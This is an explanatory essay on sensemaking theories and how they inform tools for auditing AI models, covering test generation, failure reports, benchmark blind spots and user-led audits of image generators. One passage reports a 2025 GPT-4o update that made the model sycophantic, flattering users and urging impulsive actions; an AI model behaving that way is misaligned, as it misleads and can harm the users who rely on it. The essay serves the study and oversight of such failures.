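# Sensemaking and human-AI communication in tools for auditing and overseeing AI

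## What it takes to understand how an AI model behaves

Sensemaking is the iterative process of gathering observations, organizing them and building an explanation that can guide action. Researchers in human-computer interaction apply this idea to working out how an AI model behaves. Engineers train a model on data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so even they have to observe it to learn what it does. Some of the tools researchers have built for this work include a second AI model that helps the person investigate.

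An audit is a deliberate search for failures or harmful patterns in how an AI system behaves. Oversight is the wider work of checking, understanding and correcting AI systems. It includes auditing as well as tasks such as checking the finished work of an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about research at the organisation Transluce, argued that even a model that perfectly matched human preferences would need oversight, because people would have to keep measuring how close the deployed system was to failing.

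### From one surprise to a hypothesis

Businesses use sentiment classifiers, which label text as positive or negative, to sort reviews and customer messages. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) asked six researchers with long experience of studying algorithmic harm to look for failures in one such classifier. One researcher found that it labelled the sentence "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, though most people would read it as a complaint.

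The classifier here is the target model, the AI model whose behaviour someone is investigating. Anyone who uses it relies on a mental model, a working picture of how the system behaves, to predict what it will do next. A person who expects the classifier to respond to the overall meaning of a sentence will predict "negative" for this one. The classifier's wrong label shows that this mental model needs revision. Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues argued in *What Did My AI Learn?* that data scientists need rich mental models of AI systems to train, debug and work with them, and described building these mental models as a form of sensemaking.

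The researcher who found the wedding sentence then guessed that the classifier might mislabel any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half. This guess is a behavioural hypothesis, a testable general claim about a model. It is more useful than the single sentence because it predicts how the classifier will label sentences nobody has tried yet, such as a review that praises a restaurant's food and then reports food poisoning.

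The hypothesis may also be wrong, since several explanations fit a single sentence. The word "married" might outweigh everything else, in which case the classifier would handle happy events other than weddings well. Or the classifier might misread "wasn't invited", which negates a pleasant word and contains no unpleasant one. The same researcher recalled earlier findings that language models do badly on negation. If negation were the cause, the classifier should correctly label "My best friend got married, but the day was miserable". Another of the six researchers found a failure on "They give their best effort, but they are always late", which mentions no wedding and has no negation. This supports the original hypothesis, but only weakly, because that researcher was auditing a classifier for workplace reviews. Two sentences also cannot show how often the failure occurs. Measuring that requires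 testing many sentences, including some that would count against the hypothesis.

Writing test sentences by hand is slow. The six researchers worked in AdaTest++, an auditing tool with a built-in language model. This is an assistant model, which helps the person investigate, for example by proposing tests or summarizing records. Someone with the hypothesis above can ask it for fifty sentences that begin happily and end sadly, run them through the target model and read the labels. One model can fill both the target and assistant roles. In a later audit, Rastogi and colleagues had participants test a question-answering bot that ran on the same language model that generated the tool's suggestions.

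### What an average score leaves out

People usually judge a model by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items, and reporting the share it gets right. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) showed how much this can hide. The language model RoBERTa scored 94.8% on a standard set of sentences from film reviews, but failed 54.8% of very simple items of the form "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." Three commercial classifiers, from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, failed between 90% and 100% of sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Splitting the benchmark into broad categories would not have been enough to find such problems. RoBERTa got 93.9% of the benchmark's sentences with negation right, but failed 30.2% of simple sentences in which a neutral phrase separated the negation from the praise.

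Those models are old, and better models are generally more consistent. *FormInv* (2026) tested nine models on reworded mathematical statements and found that accuracy and consistency across rewordings were very closely correlated. Even so, in 22% of theorem-model pairs, the model failed on roughly half of the rewordings. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered 100 mathematical problems in seven ways and at increasing severity, giving 4,473 tests for four models. The point at which a model failed depended on the type of alteration. All four models did poorly on conflicting instructions and on questions with an impossible premise, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

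A model's failures cluster, and the clusters can fall in areas that no benchmark covers. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) cite a model that scored 54% overall on a mathematics benchmark but between 27% and 74% on single topics. They also used a method that breaks a model's internal activity into many thousands of labelled concepts, and found 314 concepts entirely missing from a suite of ten common benchmarks. Keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for role-play was among the concepts with the least coverage, so a model could behave badly in that situation with hardly any effect on its ten scores.

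The choice of average can also affect the conclusion. *Rigor in AI* (2025) gives the example of a researcher comparing recommender systems, who can average over ratings, users or items. Depending on the data, these averages can support contradictory conclusions about which system is best.

A larger benchmark helps only up to a point, because a language model can receive a practically unlimited range of inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. If each query independently has a probability *p* of producing some failure, the chance of seeing that failure at least once in *n* queries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A test of 1,000 queries therefore has about a 1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 queries. A million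 queries from real users will almost certainly produce it, about ten times on average. Results for one wording of a query also can't safely be assumed to hold for another. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that innocent rewrites of a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Statistics can close part of this gap. Jones and colleagues used 900 samples to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000 samples, and 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. But somebody must first think of and define the behaviour to be counted.

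### When "failure" is unclear

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update early seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to release the update based on the positive signals from users. The testers' unease did not become a specific claim that someone could test before the release.

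Making such a claim specific is itself hard. Schwettmann points out that people struggle even to agree on what sycophancy is. People also change their criteria as they look at more outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine experienced developers graded the outputs of language models to set up automatic checks. They needed criteria to grade the outputs but had to do some grading to discover what those criteria were. Two of them at first rejected any list of names that contained anything other than proper nouns, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to accept those with mostly proper nouns. The paper calls this criteria drift and gives reason to doubt that more time would end it, because the participants were adapting their criteria to whatever the model produced.

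The same difficulty arises with the sentiment classifier. Some participants in the audits by Rastogi and colleagues could not decide whether "positive" was the right label for a sentence about a single mother who works to support her children. Sometimes the test itself is flawed. In *FormInv*, models appeared to fail 22.2% of the time on one type of rewording, but removing seven rewordings that had changed the meaning of the original eliminated about half of those failures.

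### What people and assistant models contribute

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) presents a testing method based on the different strengths of language models and people. A language model can quickly generate hundreds of test sentences, but many are invalid. People write tests slowly, and the quality depends on their creativity and expertise, but they can quickly tell whether a test makes sense.

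In one session, the assistant model proposed two tests for a commercial sentiment classifier. The first was that the classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative. It did, and a person knows that this is a mistake and why it matters. The second test set the same expectation for "I'm tired of being silenced", but that sentence is negative, so the user skipped the test. Both judgments depend on knowing how people talk and what offends or harms them. The assistant model's advantage is that it can propose many varied tests and find differences that few people would think to check. For example, one classifier correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but labelled "I really like this place" as neutral.

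Social context varies from person to person. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked progressive and conservative participants to write inoffensive political statements that a moderation model would wrongly flag as toxic. Each participant wrote for their own side and in the role of the other side, in either order. Other raters from the side being represented accepted the statements about twice as often when the writer belonged to that side. An audit therefore draws on what its auditors know, and an assistant model that generates more tests from theirs does not by itself fill the gaps in their experience.

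Forming hypotheses is less clearly the person's job than it once seemed. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers described several odd behaviours of AI models to a language model, left out the cause, and asked for its five best guesses. For every behaviour and every model, the cause that investigators had found was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. An assistant model can therefore supply candidate explanations as well as test sentences. Someone still has to find out which candidate is true and decide whether the behaviour is worth explaining.

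### Two design principles

Rastogi and colleagues set two goals for AdaTest++, and both apply to tools of this type in general.

The first principle is to support the person's sensemaking. To understand the classifier from a list of two hundred failing sentences, the person needs to see that forty of them turn from happy to sad, that thirty mention a minority group, and that nobody has yet tried questions. Theories of sensemaking describe people as alternating between foraging, or searching for observations that may matter, and organizing what they find. *Evalet* (2025) applies this account to the outputs of language models. A tool that follows the principle helps with both activities and lets the person go back and forth between them. It also lets them revise what counts as a failure, because people's criteria shift readily.

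The second principle is to support communication between the person and the assistant model. An auditor who has the wedding sentence knows what to look for next. If the tool offers only a button for "more like this", the assistant model may return more weddings, more best friends or more sentences with "but" in them. Rastogi and colleagues saw this problem in the earlier tool they set out to improve, which users could not steer because they could not tell what it treated as similar. Plain-language requests let the auditor state the intention directly. The auditor also needs to be able to read what the assistant model returns, judge it and correct it.

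### Verdicts and conclusions

Many tools for evaluating AI give a verdict, such as "94.8% accurate" or "harmful". This is the right design when people agree on the question and there are too many answers to read. A verdict is less helpful when the question is still open. Suppose a tool reports that a classifier fails on sentences that turn from happy to sad. With only the report, the user can either believe it or not. If the tool also shows the sentences behind the report, along with ones the classifier labelled correctly, and lets the user add more, the user can check the claim and may discover that the failures occur only in sentences with a negation.

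Schwettmann describes Docent, a Transluce tool that turns a loose description of a behaviour, such as sycophancy, into a rubric. The rubric is a written procedure for judging whether the behaviour is present in the record of an AI system's run. Docent can then apply the rubric to large numbers of records. Experts can read the rubric and object to it, so its definition of the behaviour stays open to correction.

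Helping a person reach a conclusion takes more of that person's time and exposes the conclusion to their errors. An auditor who favors the wedding hypothesis may ask the assistant model only for sentences likely to confirm it, and a responsive model will supply hundreds of them.

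## How people turn observations into understanding

Designers of auditing tools use theories of sensemaking that predate today's language models and come from studies of people who worked with large amounts of information, including course designers at Xerox, intelligence analysts and army officers. Cabrera and colleagues later drew on these theories to describe four stages in how people make sense of AI models. In all of the theories, people go back and forth between collecting facts and explaining them, but the theories differ on what makes a person give up one explanation for another.

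### The learning loop

The main case in *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993) is a course on laser printers for Xerox technicians. A team in the company's education division began designing it in the summer of 1989. Earlier courses had covered printers by market category, such as low or high copy volume. The new course was to teach what laser printers have in common, including those made by other companies, so the team first had to find out what that was.

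The team recorded what it learned in a program that worked like a set of linked forms. The form for a printer part had slots for its name, its function, the ways it fails and the parts inside it. An empty form of this kind is a schema, a structure of categories into which people sort observations. Russell and colleagues describe the work as a loop:

1. Search for a schema that captures what matters for the task.
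2. Find data and encode it in the schema, which here meant filling in the forms.
3. Notice the residue: relevant facts that have no slot, slots that stay empty, and items that fit the categories badly.
4. Change the schema to deal with the residue, by adding, merging or splitting categories, and go back to encoding.

People leave the loop when they can use the completed forms for their task, which at Xerox was writing a course outline. Russell and Stefik (1993), in a longer draft also titled *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking*, point out that sensemaking would be trivial if filling in the forms brought no surprises, because anyone could define the forms once and then fill them in. Russell and Stefik compare residue to the residuals in John Tukey's exploratory data analysis, the part of the data that a statistical description leaves unexplained.

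The Xerox team went through four versions of its schema. The first had no place for components, mechanisms or ways of failing, so two people describing the same printer might not record the same things. The second made more of these properties explicit but had no way to describe parts within parts. The third added this but did not clearly separate subsystems from components, and two careful people could still describe the same printer quite differently. The fourth removed that ambiguity.

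### What sensemaking costs

Each step of the loop takes time and effort. Russell and colleagues write the total cost as a sum:

*C*(total) = *C*(target task) + *C*(finding a representation) + *C*(encoding) + *C*(finding data)

The target task is whatever the person needs the understanding for. The other three terms make up the effort sensemaking takes. Finding data includes locating documents and picking out the relevant passages.

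At Xerox, the last two terms accounted for most of the time. The lead group spent two months designing the schema. Three groups then spent five months extracting information about 21 printers, each with 300 to 6,000 pages of manuals and engineering documents. Each day, each group went through about 190 pages and filled in about 30 forms. Russell and colleagues say that extracting and encoding data took over 75% of the project's time. Based on the stage lengths in their paper, the five months were closer to 70% of the total, though the lead group also did some encoding while it tested its schemas.

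This work made the later steps cheap. A program grouped similar parts and functions by calculating a distance between every two items *i* and *j*:

*d*(*i*, *j*) = Σ *w*ₖ · *δ*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Here *δ*ₖ is the difference between the two items on property *k*, and *w*ₖ is the importance the team gave to that property. If the groups looked wrong, such as when nearly everything fell into one, the team adjusted the weights and ran the program again. Course designers usually do this informally, because repeating the calculation by hand takes far too much effort. The program could do it only because the fourth schema made people record the same properties in the same way. Clustering took four days, and the designers could consider two to three times as many properties as before. They also estimated that, with another tool, they tried about ten times as many topic orders as in earlier courses.

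Saving time on one step therefore lets people spend more time on the others. But Russell and colleagues note that when the deadline is short, a manual method gives better results than one that needs months of encoding first.

They also draw on biologists' models of how animals look for food to argue that people should become choosier when information becomes easier to get. Suppose an auditor needs thirty minutes to find a revealing failure and five minutes to study it, and gains ten units of information from it, or about 0.29 units a minute. A routine failure that takes four minutes to study and yields two units gives 0.5 a minute, so it is worth studying when one turns up. Now suppose an assistant model cuts the search for revealing failures to six minutes. Studying only those now gives 10 units in 11 minutes, or about 0.91 a minute, so stopping to study a routine failure would lower the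 auditor's average. A tool that gives people more information should therefore also help them skip most of it.

This calculation assumes a single person doing one thing at a time. Russell and colleagues warned that it does not hold when several parties work on a problem, especially if some of them are computers with different costs. This applies to an auditor working with an assistant model, because the model can read and sort while the person thinks, and its time costs much less than the person's.

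The evidence for the loop is broad but loose. Russell and colleagues found it in every project they studied, including the four they diagrammed: the printer course, a study group's report on a new technology, a high-school algebra course and a business analyst's newsletter. But they relied partly on retrospective studies, and the longer draft describes its three cases as successful. The loop may fit every case because it is universal or because it is general enough to fit anything. Berret and Munzner (2022), in *Iceberg Sensemaking*, object that models of sensemaking focus on success and largely neglect how and why sensemaking fails. The printer case also has no comparison team, so the reported gain in quality rests on the designers' impressions.

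### Foraging and building a case

Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, who co-wrote the 1993 paper, later studied intelligence analysts and published a more detailed model in 2005. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) describes the model and reports interviews with ten analysts. Each analyst recounted an important assignment that had ended in a strategic report. The analysts worked under time pressure, with far more material than they could read, and had to judge which sources to trust when some might be deceptive.

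The model describes how information changes from raw material into a product. The table also shows the equivalent for someone auditing a chatbot that may flatter its users.

| Stage | What the analyst has | What the auditor has |
|---|---|---|
| External sources | Everything the analyst could search | All the conversations the auditor could read or generate |
| Shoebox | Items set aside because they may be relevant | Two hundred conversations in which users ask for an opinion |
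| Evidence file | Specific passages taken from those items | Replies that praise a bad plan |
| Schema | The evidence in an organized form, such as a timeline | Replies sorted by what the user seemed to want |
| Hypotheses | Possible conclusions with the arguments for them | "It praises plans that users sound excited about" |
| Presentation | A report or briefing | A report to the chatbot's developers |

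Pirolli divides an analyst's work into two loops. In the foraging loop, the analyst searches for information, filters it, reads it and extracts what matters. In the sensemaking loop, the analyst builds a mental model that best fits the evidence. Later stages take more effort and produce more structured information.

Analysts move back and forth between the stages. Working upwards, from data to theory, the auditor might notice a few odd replies, sort them and arrive at the hypothesis about excited users. Working downwards, from theory to data, the auditor checks whether the evidence file supports that hypothesis. If the file contains only excited users, the auditor returns to the shoebox for hesitant ones, and generates new conversations if there are too few. Pirolli describes analysts as mixing the two directions opportunistically. A tool that only condenses many conversations into a summary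 doesn't support the downward half of this process.

Pirolli drew two aims for technology from the interviews and related studies. In the foraging loop, tools should help an analyst get through more useful data in a given time. In the sensemaking loop, they should reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or keep evidence that fits a hypothesis and neglect evidence that could refute it. These aims can conflict, since an auditor may read twice as many conversations, all chosen to fit one hypothesis.

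His project used analysis of competing hypotheses, a method developed by Richards Heuer, to try to serve both aims. The analyst draws a grid with hypotheses along one side and evidence along the other, marks how each piece of evidence bears on each hypothesis, and then tries to disprove the hypotheses. The grid makes it easier to notice evidence that distinguishes one hypothesis from another. The wedding sentence would do little to distinguish the explanations based on the word "married", on negation and on the turn from happy to sad, because it fits all three.

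The results were modest. Pirolli summarizes an earlier study of the method on paper, in which everyone showed confirmation bias, but people using the method distorted the evidence less than people without it. The method helped non-experts more than experts. In another study, analysts who tried the software were confident that it would make their work more thorough. But when Pirolli's group compared the software with doing the method by hand, people using the software considered no more evidence and generated no more hypotheses.

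The group then built a version for teams. Teams whose members started with different biases showed less confirmation bias than teams whose members started with the same bias, but they did no better than people working alone. Pirolli suggests that the effort of collaborating cancelled out the benefit, and notes that users found many things to improve in the software. The same could happen with an assistant model if directing it and reading its replies takes more effort than it saves.

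Ten interviews about one occupation are a narrow basis for a general model. The interviewers caution that intelligence work varies widely and that generalizing from one kind of analyst is risky. People recalling a finished assignment may also make it sound tidier than it was. In *Tracing the microstructure of sensemaking*, Takayama and Card (2008) acknowledge that existing models describe high-level processes and abstract trends. They instead examine what junior and senior analysts do at a finer scale. The two-loop model is useful for listing what a tool should support, but it doesn't predict what a person will do next.

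### Data and frames

The two models above begin with existing data that someone has to find and organize. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues questioned that starting point. *Data-Frame Theory*, Klein's short statement of the theory he introduced in 2006 with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman, describes sensemaking as "fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data". A frame is an explanatory structure, such as a story or a map, that accounts for the data and guides the search for more. It also affects what a person treats as data. For example, someone who believes that a classifier struggles with negation will treat the word "wasn't" as evidence and "friend" as background.

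Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) report in *FOCUS* on the three-year army project in which they developed the theory. They argue that one or two key facts act as anchors that suggest an initial frame, which then directs the search for further information. *Klein et al*, Matuschak's reading notes on a 2007 chapter by Klein and colleagues, gives the number of anchors as three or four at most. By either count, people start explaining from only a few facts. Whether such early commitment helps or harms is disputed.

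Sieck and colleagues distinguish six things people do with a frame. One of their test scenarios, adapted from a real case, helps show how they differ. An American officer newly posted to Afghanistan learns that a provincial governor supports the government and has had no known ties to its enemies for ten years. Then reports arrive that the governor has met with those enemies more than once. When an officer confronts him, he gives a roundabout answer about changing society's belief that people who do wrong once will do it again.

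An officer who sees the governor as an ally can *elaborate* that frame by adding facts that fit, such as the governor's lack of a military background. Because the meetings don't fit, the officer may *question* the frame by asking who was there and how reliable the reports are, or *preserve* it by deciding that the governor was trying to win the enemies over. The officer can also *compare* frames by asking whether "ally" or "secret opponent" explains more of the facts. An officer who concludes that the governor is a pragmatist dealing with both sides has *reframed* the situation. An officer who can't make sense of the facts has to *seek* a frame, perhaps by looking for new anchors.

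Preserving a frame is sometimes right, since reports can be wrong, but it can also prolong a mistake. The project collected fourteen accounts of people getting lost while driving, and one pattern it describes is "bending the map", or explaining away differences between the map and the surroundings. This part of the theory partly answers Berret and Munzner's objection, because it describes how sensemaking fails as well as how it works. However, the accounts are weak evidence because they came from volunteers among the researchers at Klein's own company.

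Sieck and colleagues also studied people working on a problem. Army specialists in information operations, which use information to influence events, read a series of reports based on peacekeeping in Bosnia. In one series, scattered messages about sewage in a refugee camp led up to an outbreak of cholera that spread to a second camp. Experts and novices reasoned in much the same way, but experts made more connections, and novices were more likely to dismiss important messages as noise. The researchers concluded that there was little to gain from teaching novices to think like experts, because what they lacked was knowledge of how such situations work.

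In a later analysis of eleven of these specialists, both novices and experts rarely compared explanations on their own. Coders classified what the specialists said when summarizing their understanding. Of the sensemaking statements, 61% of the novices' and 64% of the experts' elaborated a frame, 37% and 32% involved questioning, and only 2% and 5% acknowledged more than one interpretation.

The coders also had a category for remarks about anomalies, facts that clash with other facts or with the person's interpretation, but no statements fell into it. This fits poorly with the project's claim that an anomaly or uncertainty usually triggers sensemaking. It doesn't refute the claim, because participants gave these summaries after reading several reports and may have resolved any surprises by then. But the analysis couldn't confirm it either, and the data were too sparse to separate all six activities.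 Most of the support for all six comes from incidents that the team gathered or reread, including earlier interviews with firefighters, nurses and naval crews.

Two other accounts of sensemaking come from outside cognitive psychology. Karl Weick, who studied organizations, described how people, often together, alternate between particular facts and explanations until they have an account plausible enough to act on. Sieck and colleagues credit him with the concept and set out to supply the cognitive detail. Brenda Dervin, a communication researcher, pictured a person moving through a situation who meets a gap in understanding and has to bridge it. Agarwal (2013) traces the history of her work and quotes her remark that others variously call it a theory, a set of methods, a methodology and a body of findings. On both accounts, the same output can puzzle one auditor and seem unremarkable to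 another, depending on what each was trying to do.

### What starts a change of mind

Russell and colleagues argue that people change a schema when working with it takes too much effort. Residue, the information that doesn't fit the schema, builds up, or the task turns out to need something new, and reorganizing the categories makes the remaining steps easier. This explains changes in how people organize information better than changes in what they believe. The Xerox team could have revised its forms three times without changing its beliefs about any of the printers. It also implies that people will tolerate residue that doesn't make their work harder. For example, an auditor can leave ten puzzling sentences in a folder called "other" indefinitely if nobody asks about them.

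In Pirolli's later work the cause is the weight of evidence. Pirolli, in *Human-computer sensemaking models and the challenges of incorporating artificial intelligence*, a set of slides, models analysts as approximately following Bayes' rule:

Pr(*H* | *E*) = Pr(*E* | *H*) · Pr(*H*) / Pr(*E*)

The probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing evidence *E* depends on how probable it was before and on how strongly it predicted that evidence. People can therefore change their minds gradually, as each item that is more likely under one hypothesis than another shifts some belief toward the first. The slides also list confirmation bias among the errors that such models should reproduce, so the rule at best approximates how people reason. The rule also applies only to evidence the person has looked at, which is why the search for evidence matters so much in the two-loop model.

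Klein and colleagues give the most weight to violated expectations, and Weick's and Dervin's accounts are similar. Someone who expects "negative" and sees "positive" has a reason to reconsider. But an anomaly can only start the process, because a person can explain the surprise away and keep their frame. And a person whose frame treats a fact as noise may not be surprised by it at all.

The two accounts therefore disagree mainly about how visible contrary evidence is. In the learning loop, it is visible as residue, the material that doesn't fit the forms, whereas in the data-frame theory the frame can hide it. Each position suits the cases it draws on. The Xerox team spent months applying a written schema to every printer, so misfits had to show up. The officers kept their frames in their heads and decided as they read which messages mattered. An auditor who sorts every test result into written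 categories works more like the Xerox team, while one who skims outputs and chats with an assistant model works more like the officers.

This is a strong reason for tool designers to keep categories, and the outputs that fit none of them, on the screen. A tool can count the uncategorized outputs and show them regularly, so that people ignore them only by choice. It can also make reorganizing easier. When the Xerox team changed its schema, someone had to fill in forms again, which discourages people from changing a schema late in a project. A language model can re-sort thousands of outputs into new categories in minutes, which removes much of the most laborious work in the 1993 case, but people then have to check that the model sorted the outputs correctly.

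The two-loop model also requires links between stages, so that an auditor can go from a hypothesis back to the evidence, from the evidence to the full conversation, and from there to a new search. Pirolli defines the goal in his slides as more useful knowledge for the time spent, rather than more information, and counts less bias and better judgments of a source's credibility as improvements. A tool that shows fewer examples could meet this goal better than one that shows more, provided it doesn't select only those that suit the current hypothesis.

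If surprise depends on expectation, a tool can ask the auditor to predict an output before revealing it. It can also show a second explanation next to the favored one, since the officers rarely made this comparison unprompted. The finding that novices lack knowledge more than reasoning skills suggests that the tool should also show examples of failures that experienced auditors have found in similar models. These would give newcomers more frames to recognize.

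The theories suggest different answers to whether a tool should supply the categories. In the cost equation, ready-made categories remove the work of finding a representation, and Russell and colleagues point out that people can then spend the saved time on other steps. In the data-frame theory, those categories are also a frame, which affects what the auditor notices. An auditor who starts with a folder labelled "negation" may file the wedding sentence there at once and never try a sentence that turns from happy to sad without a "not" in it.

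## How investigators find and group model failures

Theories of sensemaking describe people working through manuals, field reports and messages. Someone studying an AI model, by contrast, can run it on a new input whenever they want more evidence. In *What Did My AI Learn?*, Cabrera and colleagues adapted Pirolli and Card's two loops into a framework for this work.

### The four stages

Rastogi and colleagues list the framework's stages as surprise, schemas, hypotheses and assessment. Suppose a model checks passport photographs and decides whether the person is wearing glasses. Someone investigating it would go through the stages like this:

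1. Surprise: the investigator looks at photographs alongside the model's outputs and notices one that is unexpected, such as a man in glasses whom the model marks as wearing none.
2. Schemas: the investigator collects similar cases and sorts them, perhaps into faces with thin frames and faces partly covered by hair.
3. Hypotheses: the investigator makes a general claim about a group, such as "the model misses glasses with thin or clear frames".
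4. Assessment: the investigator tries the claim on further photographs, including some that could refute it.

*Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives the first stage a plainer name, "collecting instances and outputs". The difference between collecting outputs and being surprised by them matters for tool design. A program can collect ten thousand outputs, but a person needs some expectation of what they should be to find any of them surprising.

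Cabrera and colleagues checked the framework by showing how existing tools for analysing AI fit into it. They also used it to design AIFinnity, a tool for examining models that work with images and text. Moore, Liao and Subramonyam (2023) describe the tool in *fAIlureNotes*, where they call it Affinity. Engineers use it to filter images, inspect the model's output, sort the images into groups called schemas, and write a hypothesis about why the model failed on each group.

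Ten data scientists then thought aloud while using AIFinnity to choose an image captioning model, which writes descriptions of pictures. Cabrera and colleagues found that the tool's workflow reflected how the participants thought and helped them discover and validate various model behaviours. This supports the framework, though people using a tool arranged in four stages will tend to work in those stages. This kind of study also can't show whether the participants would have chosen a worse model without the tool.

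Practitioners' descriptions of their own jobs provide some further support. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, an education researcher described meeting with colleagues to propose explanations for a model's behavior, then checking whether the explanations held for thousands of students and not just one. A participant from a self-driving car company recognized the same workflow but said the company's version was more manual and usually happened after something had gone wrong.

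### Where surprising cases come from

The simplest way to find failures is for investigators to probe the model themselves. Moore and colleagues asked ten designers, researchers and product managers to imagine an app that teaches vocabulary by naming the objects in a photograph, and to look for pictures that an existing object detector would get wrong. One participant, who had heard that such models do badly on people of colour, found that the detector missed a dark-skinned person in a photograph. He then tried someone with many facial tattoos, and the detector missed that person too. Another imagined a physics student abroad and found that the detector labelled planets as "balls". A third tried a croissant, which the detector labelled a cat because it had not been trained with a croissant category.

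Probing lets a person follow up a surprise immediately, but what they try depends on what they already know or can imagine, and they may not use everything they know. When Wesley Deng and colleagues interviewed 11 members of the public who were testing an image generator, most did not draw on their personal experience until the researchers told them to. Once they did, they found more to comment on.

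A tool can widen the search for failures by generating inputs. *fAIlureNotes*, the 2023 tool that Moore and colleagues built after their interviews, could create a photograph from a short description, or rotate, blur and brighten an existing one. It also suggested what to try next. If the detector recognized a cat, for example, the tool might suggest many cats or a cat at night, since such models tend to struggle with cluttered and dark images. In a study with ten other practitioners, people generated images about three times per session, but only one person used a suggested description, and only once. The participants wanted help making images more than help choosing which ones to make. Later tools give language models a larger part in that choice. For example, *Vipera* (2025), a tool for auditing image generators, combines visual displays with guidance from a language model. Generated inputs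 also leave gaps, however, because, as Rastogi and colleagues point out, language models don't adequately represent the diversity of the real world.

Other people can also find surprising failures. An early project, Beat the Machine, asked people to find web pages that a hate speech classifier would get wrong, and they quickly found pages that it misclassified with high confidence. The project did not resolve how to combine these separate errors into a general account of the classifier's failures. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) took up that problem in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* by collecting failure reports, in which users briefly describe how or why a model went wrong.

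Whether investigators should ask how or why a model failed depends on the task. If a captioning model describes a dog holding a frisbee as holding a tennis ball, a developer needs to know how the caption is wrong. If a glasses detector outputs "no glasses" for a person wearing them, the error is obvious, so the useful question is why it happened. The frames might have been thin, or the person might have been looking sideways.

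A company can collect such reports from users of a deployed product, who come across failures nobody at the company knew about. Cabrera and colleagues instead paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, $1 each to explain three errors. Paying workers is faster and easier to control, but the developer must already have a set of known errors to show them, and they can offer new explanations for those errors but can't reveal others. Both methods work only where people can understand the model's input and output, so for many financial and signal-processing systems, experts would have to write the reports.

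### Everyday users as auditors

Because users know the people and places involved, they may notice harms that developers overlook. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier study in which people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated images and found that these often showed disabled people as sad, lonely and in wheelchairs. Their workflow and website for auditing by users, *WeAudit*, is based on interviews with 11 members of the public and seven people who develop generative AI products.

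The workflow joins two loops. In the Investigate loop, users explore prompts, inspect the resulting images, reflect on who the images might harm, and report what they found. In the Deliberate loop, they discuss the reports and verify one another's findings. Reflecting and reporting belong to both loops because they provide material for discussion, and discussion can prompt users to investigate further.

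On the website, users can place the images from two prompts side by side and return to earlier prompts. They can browse 50 examples from expert audits and see which social groups and types of harm other people have covered. To report a finding, they describe what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like if the problem were fixed. The suggested fix often clarifies what the user objected to, even if developers never adopt it.

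Deng and colleagues tested the website with 45 students at a US university, who audited the image generator Stable Diffusion. The main auditing session took 40 minutes, and the rest of the three-week study was for optional discussion in an online forum. The students submitted 164 reports, and 17 of them posted 62 comments.

Comparing prompts seems to have helped students notice surprising results. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until they compared them with those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Students spent 82.6% of their auditing time on the comparison page, and 74% of the reports compared prompts. These figures show that students used the feature heavily, but without a group that lacked it, we can't tell how many more harms it helped them find. Comparison may help because the second set of images gives people an expectation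 for the first, even if they had none before.

The expert examples had mixed effects. Students who viewed more of them also submitted more reports per prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77), and some said the examples got them started. But heavy users often submitted close variations of the examples. For instance, right after viewing a comparison of professional and unprofessional hairstyles, one student reported on professional and unprofessional head shots.

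The reports also clustered around familiar topics. Race and gender made up 69% of the tags for affected groups, and nobody tagged a report with both disability and education. This happened even though the website pointed out neglected topics, which 12 students said encouraged them to explore those topics. The number of reports about a topic therefore depends as much on what the auditors thought to look for as on how often the model fails there. If a company used these reports to rank Stable Diffusion's problems, race would come first partly because the students focused on it.

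Checking the reports introduced another distortion. Deng and colleagues paid 84 online workers to judge whether they could understand why a reporter considered an image harmful. On average, about 80% could. But in a few cases, most of the workers did not understand the harm, although every member of the research team did. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reporters belonged to marginalized groups with few members among the workers. A majority vote would have removed these reports, even though users are involved mainly to contribute such knowledge.

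Ten industry practitioners then reviewed the website and the reports. All found that the reports helped them understand the harms users perceived, and all could imagine using side-by-side comparison when they involve users in audits. Several valued the students' disagreements because the reasons behind them were more informative than a vote count. Several also said that comments expressing surprise would help them decide what to fix first. One said these comments show how people might react if someone posted the images on social media. Deng and colleagues caution that setting priorities this way serves a company's wish to avoid bad publicity more than it serves the people the images harm.

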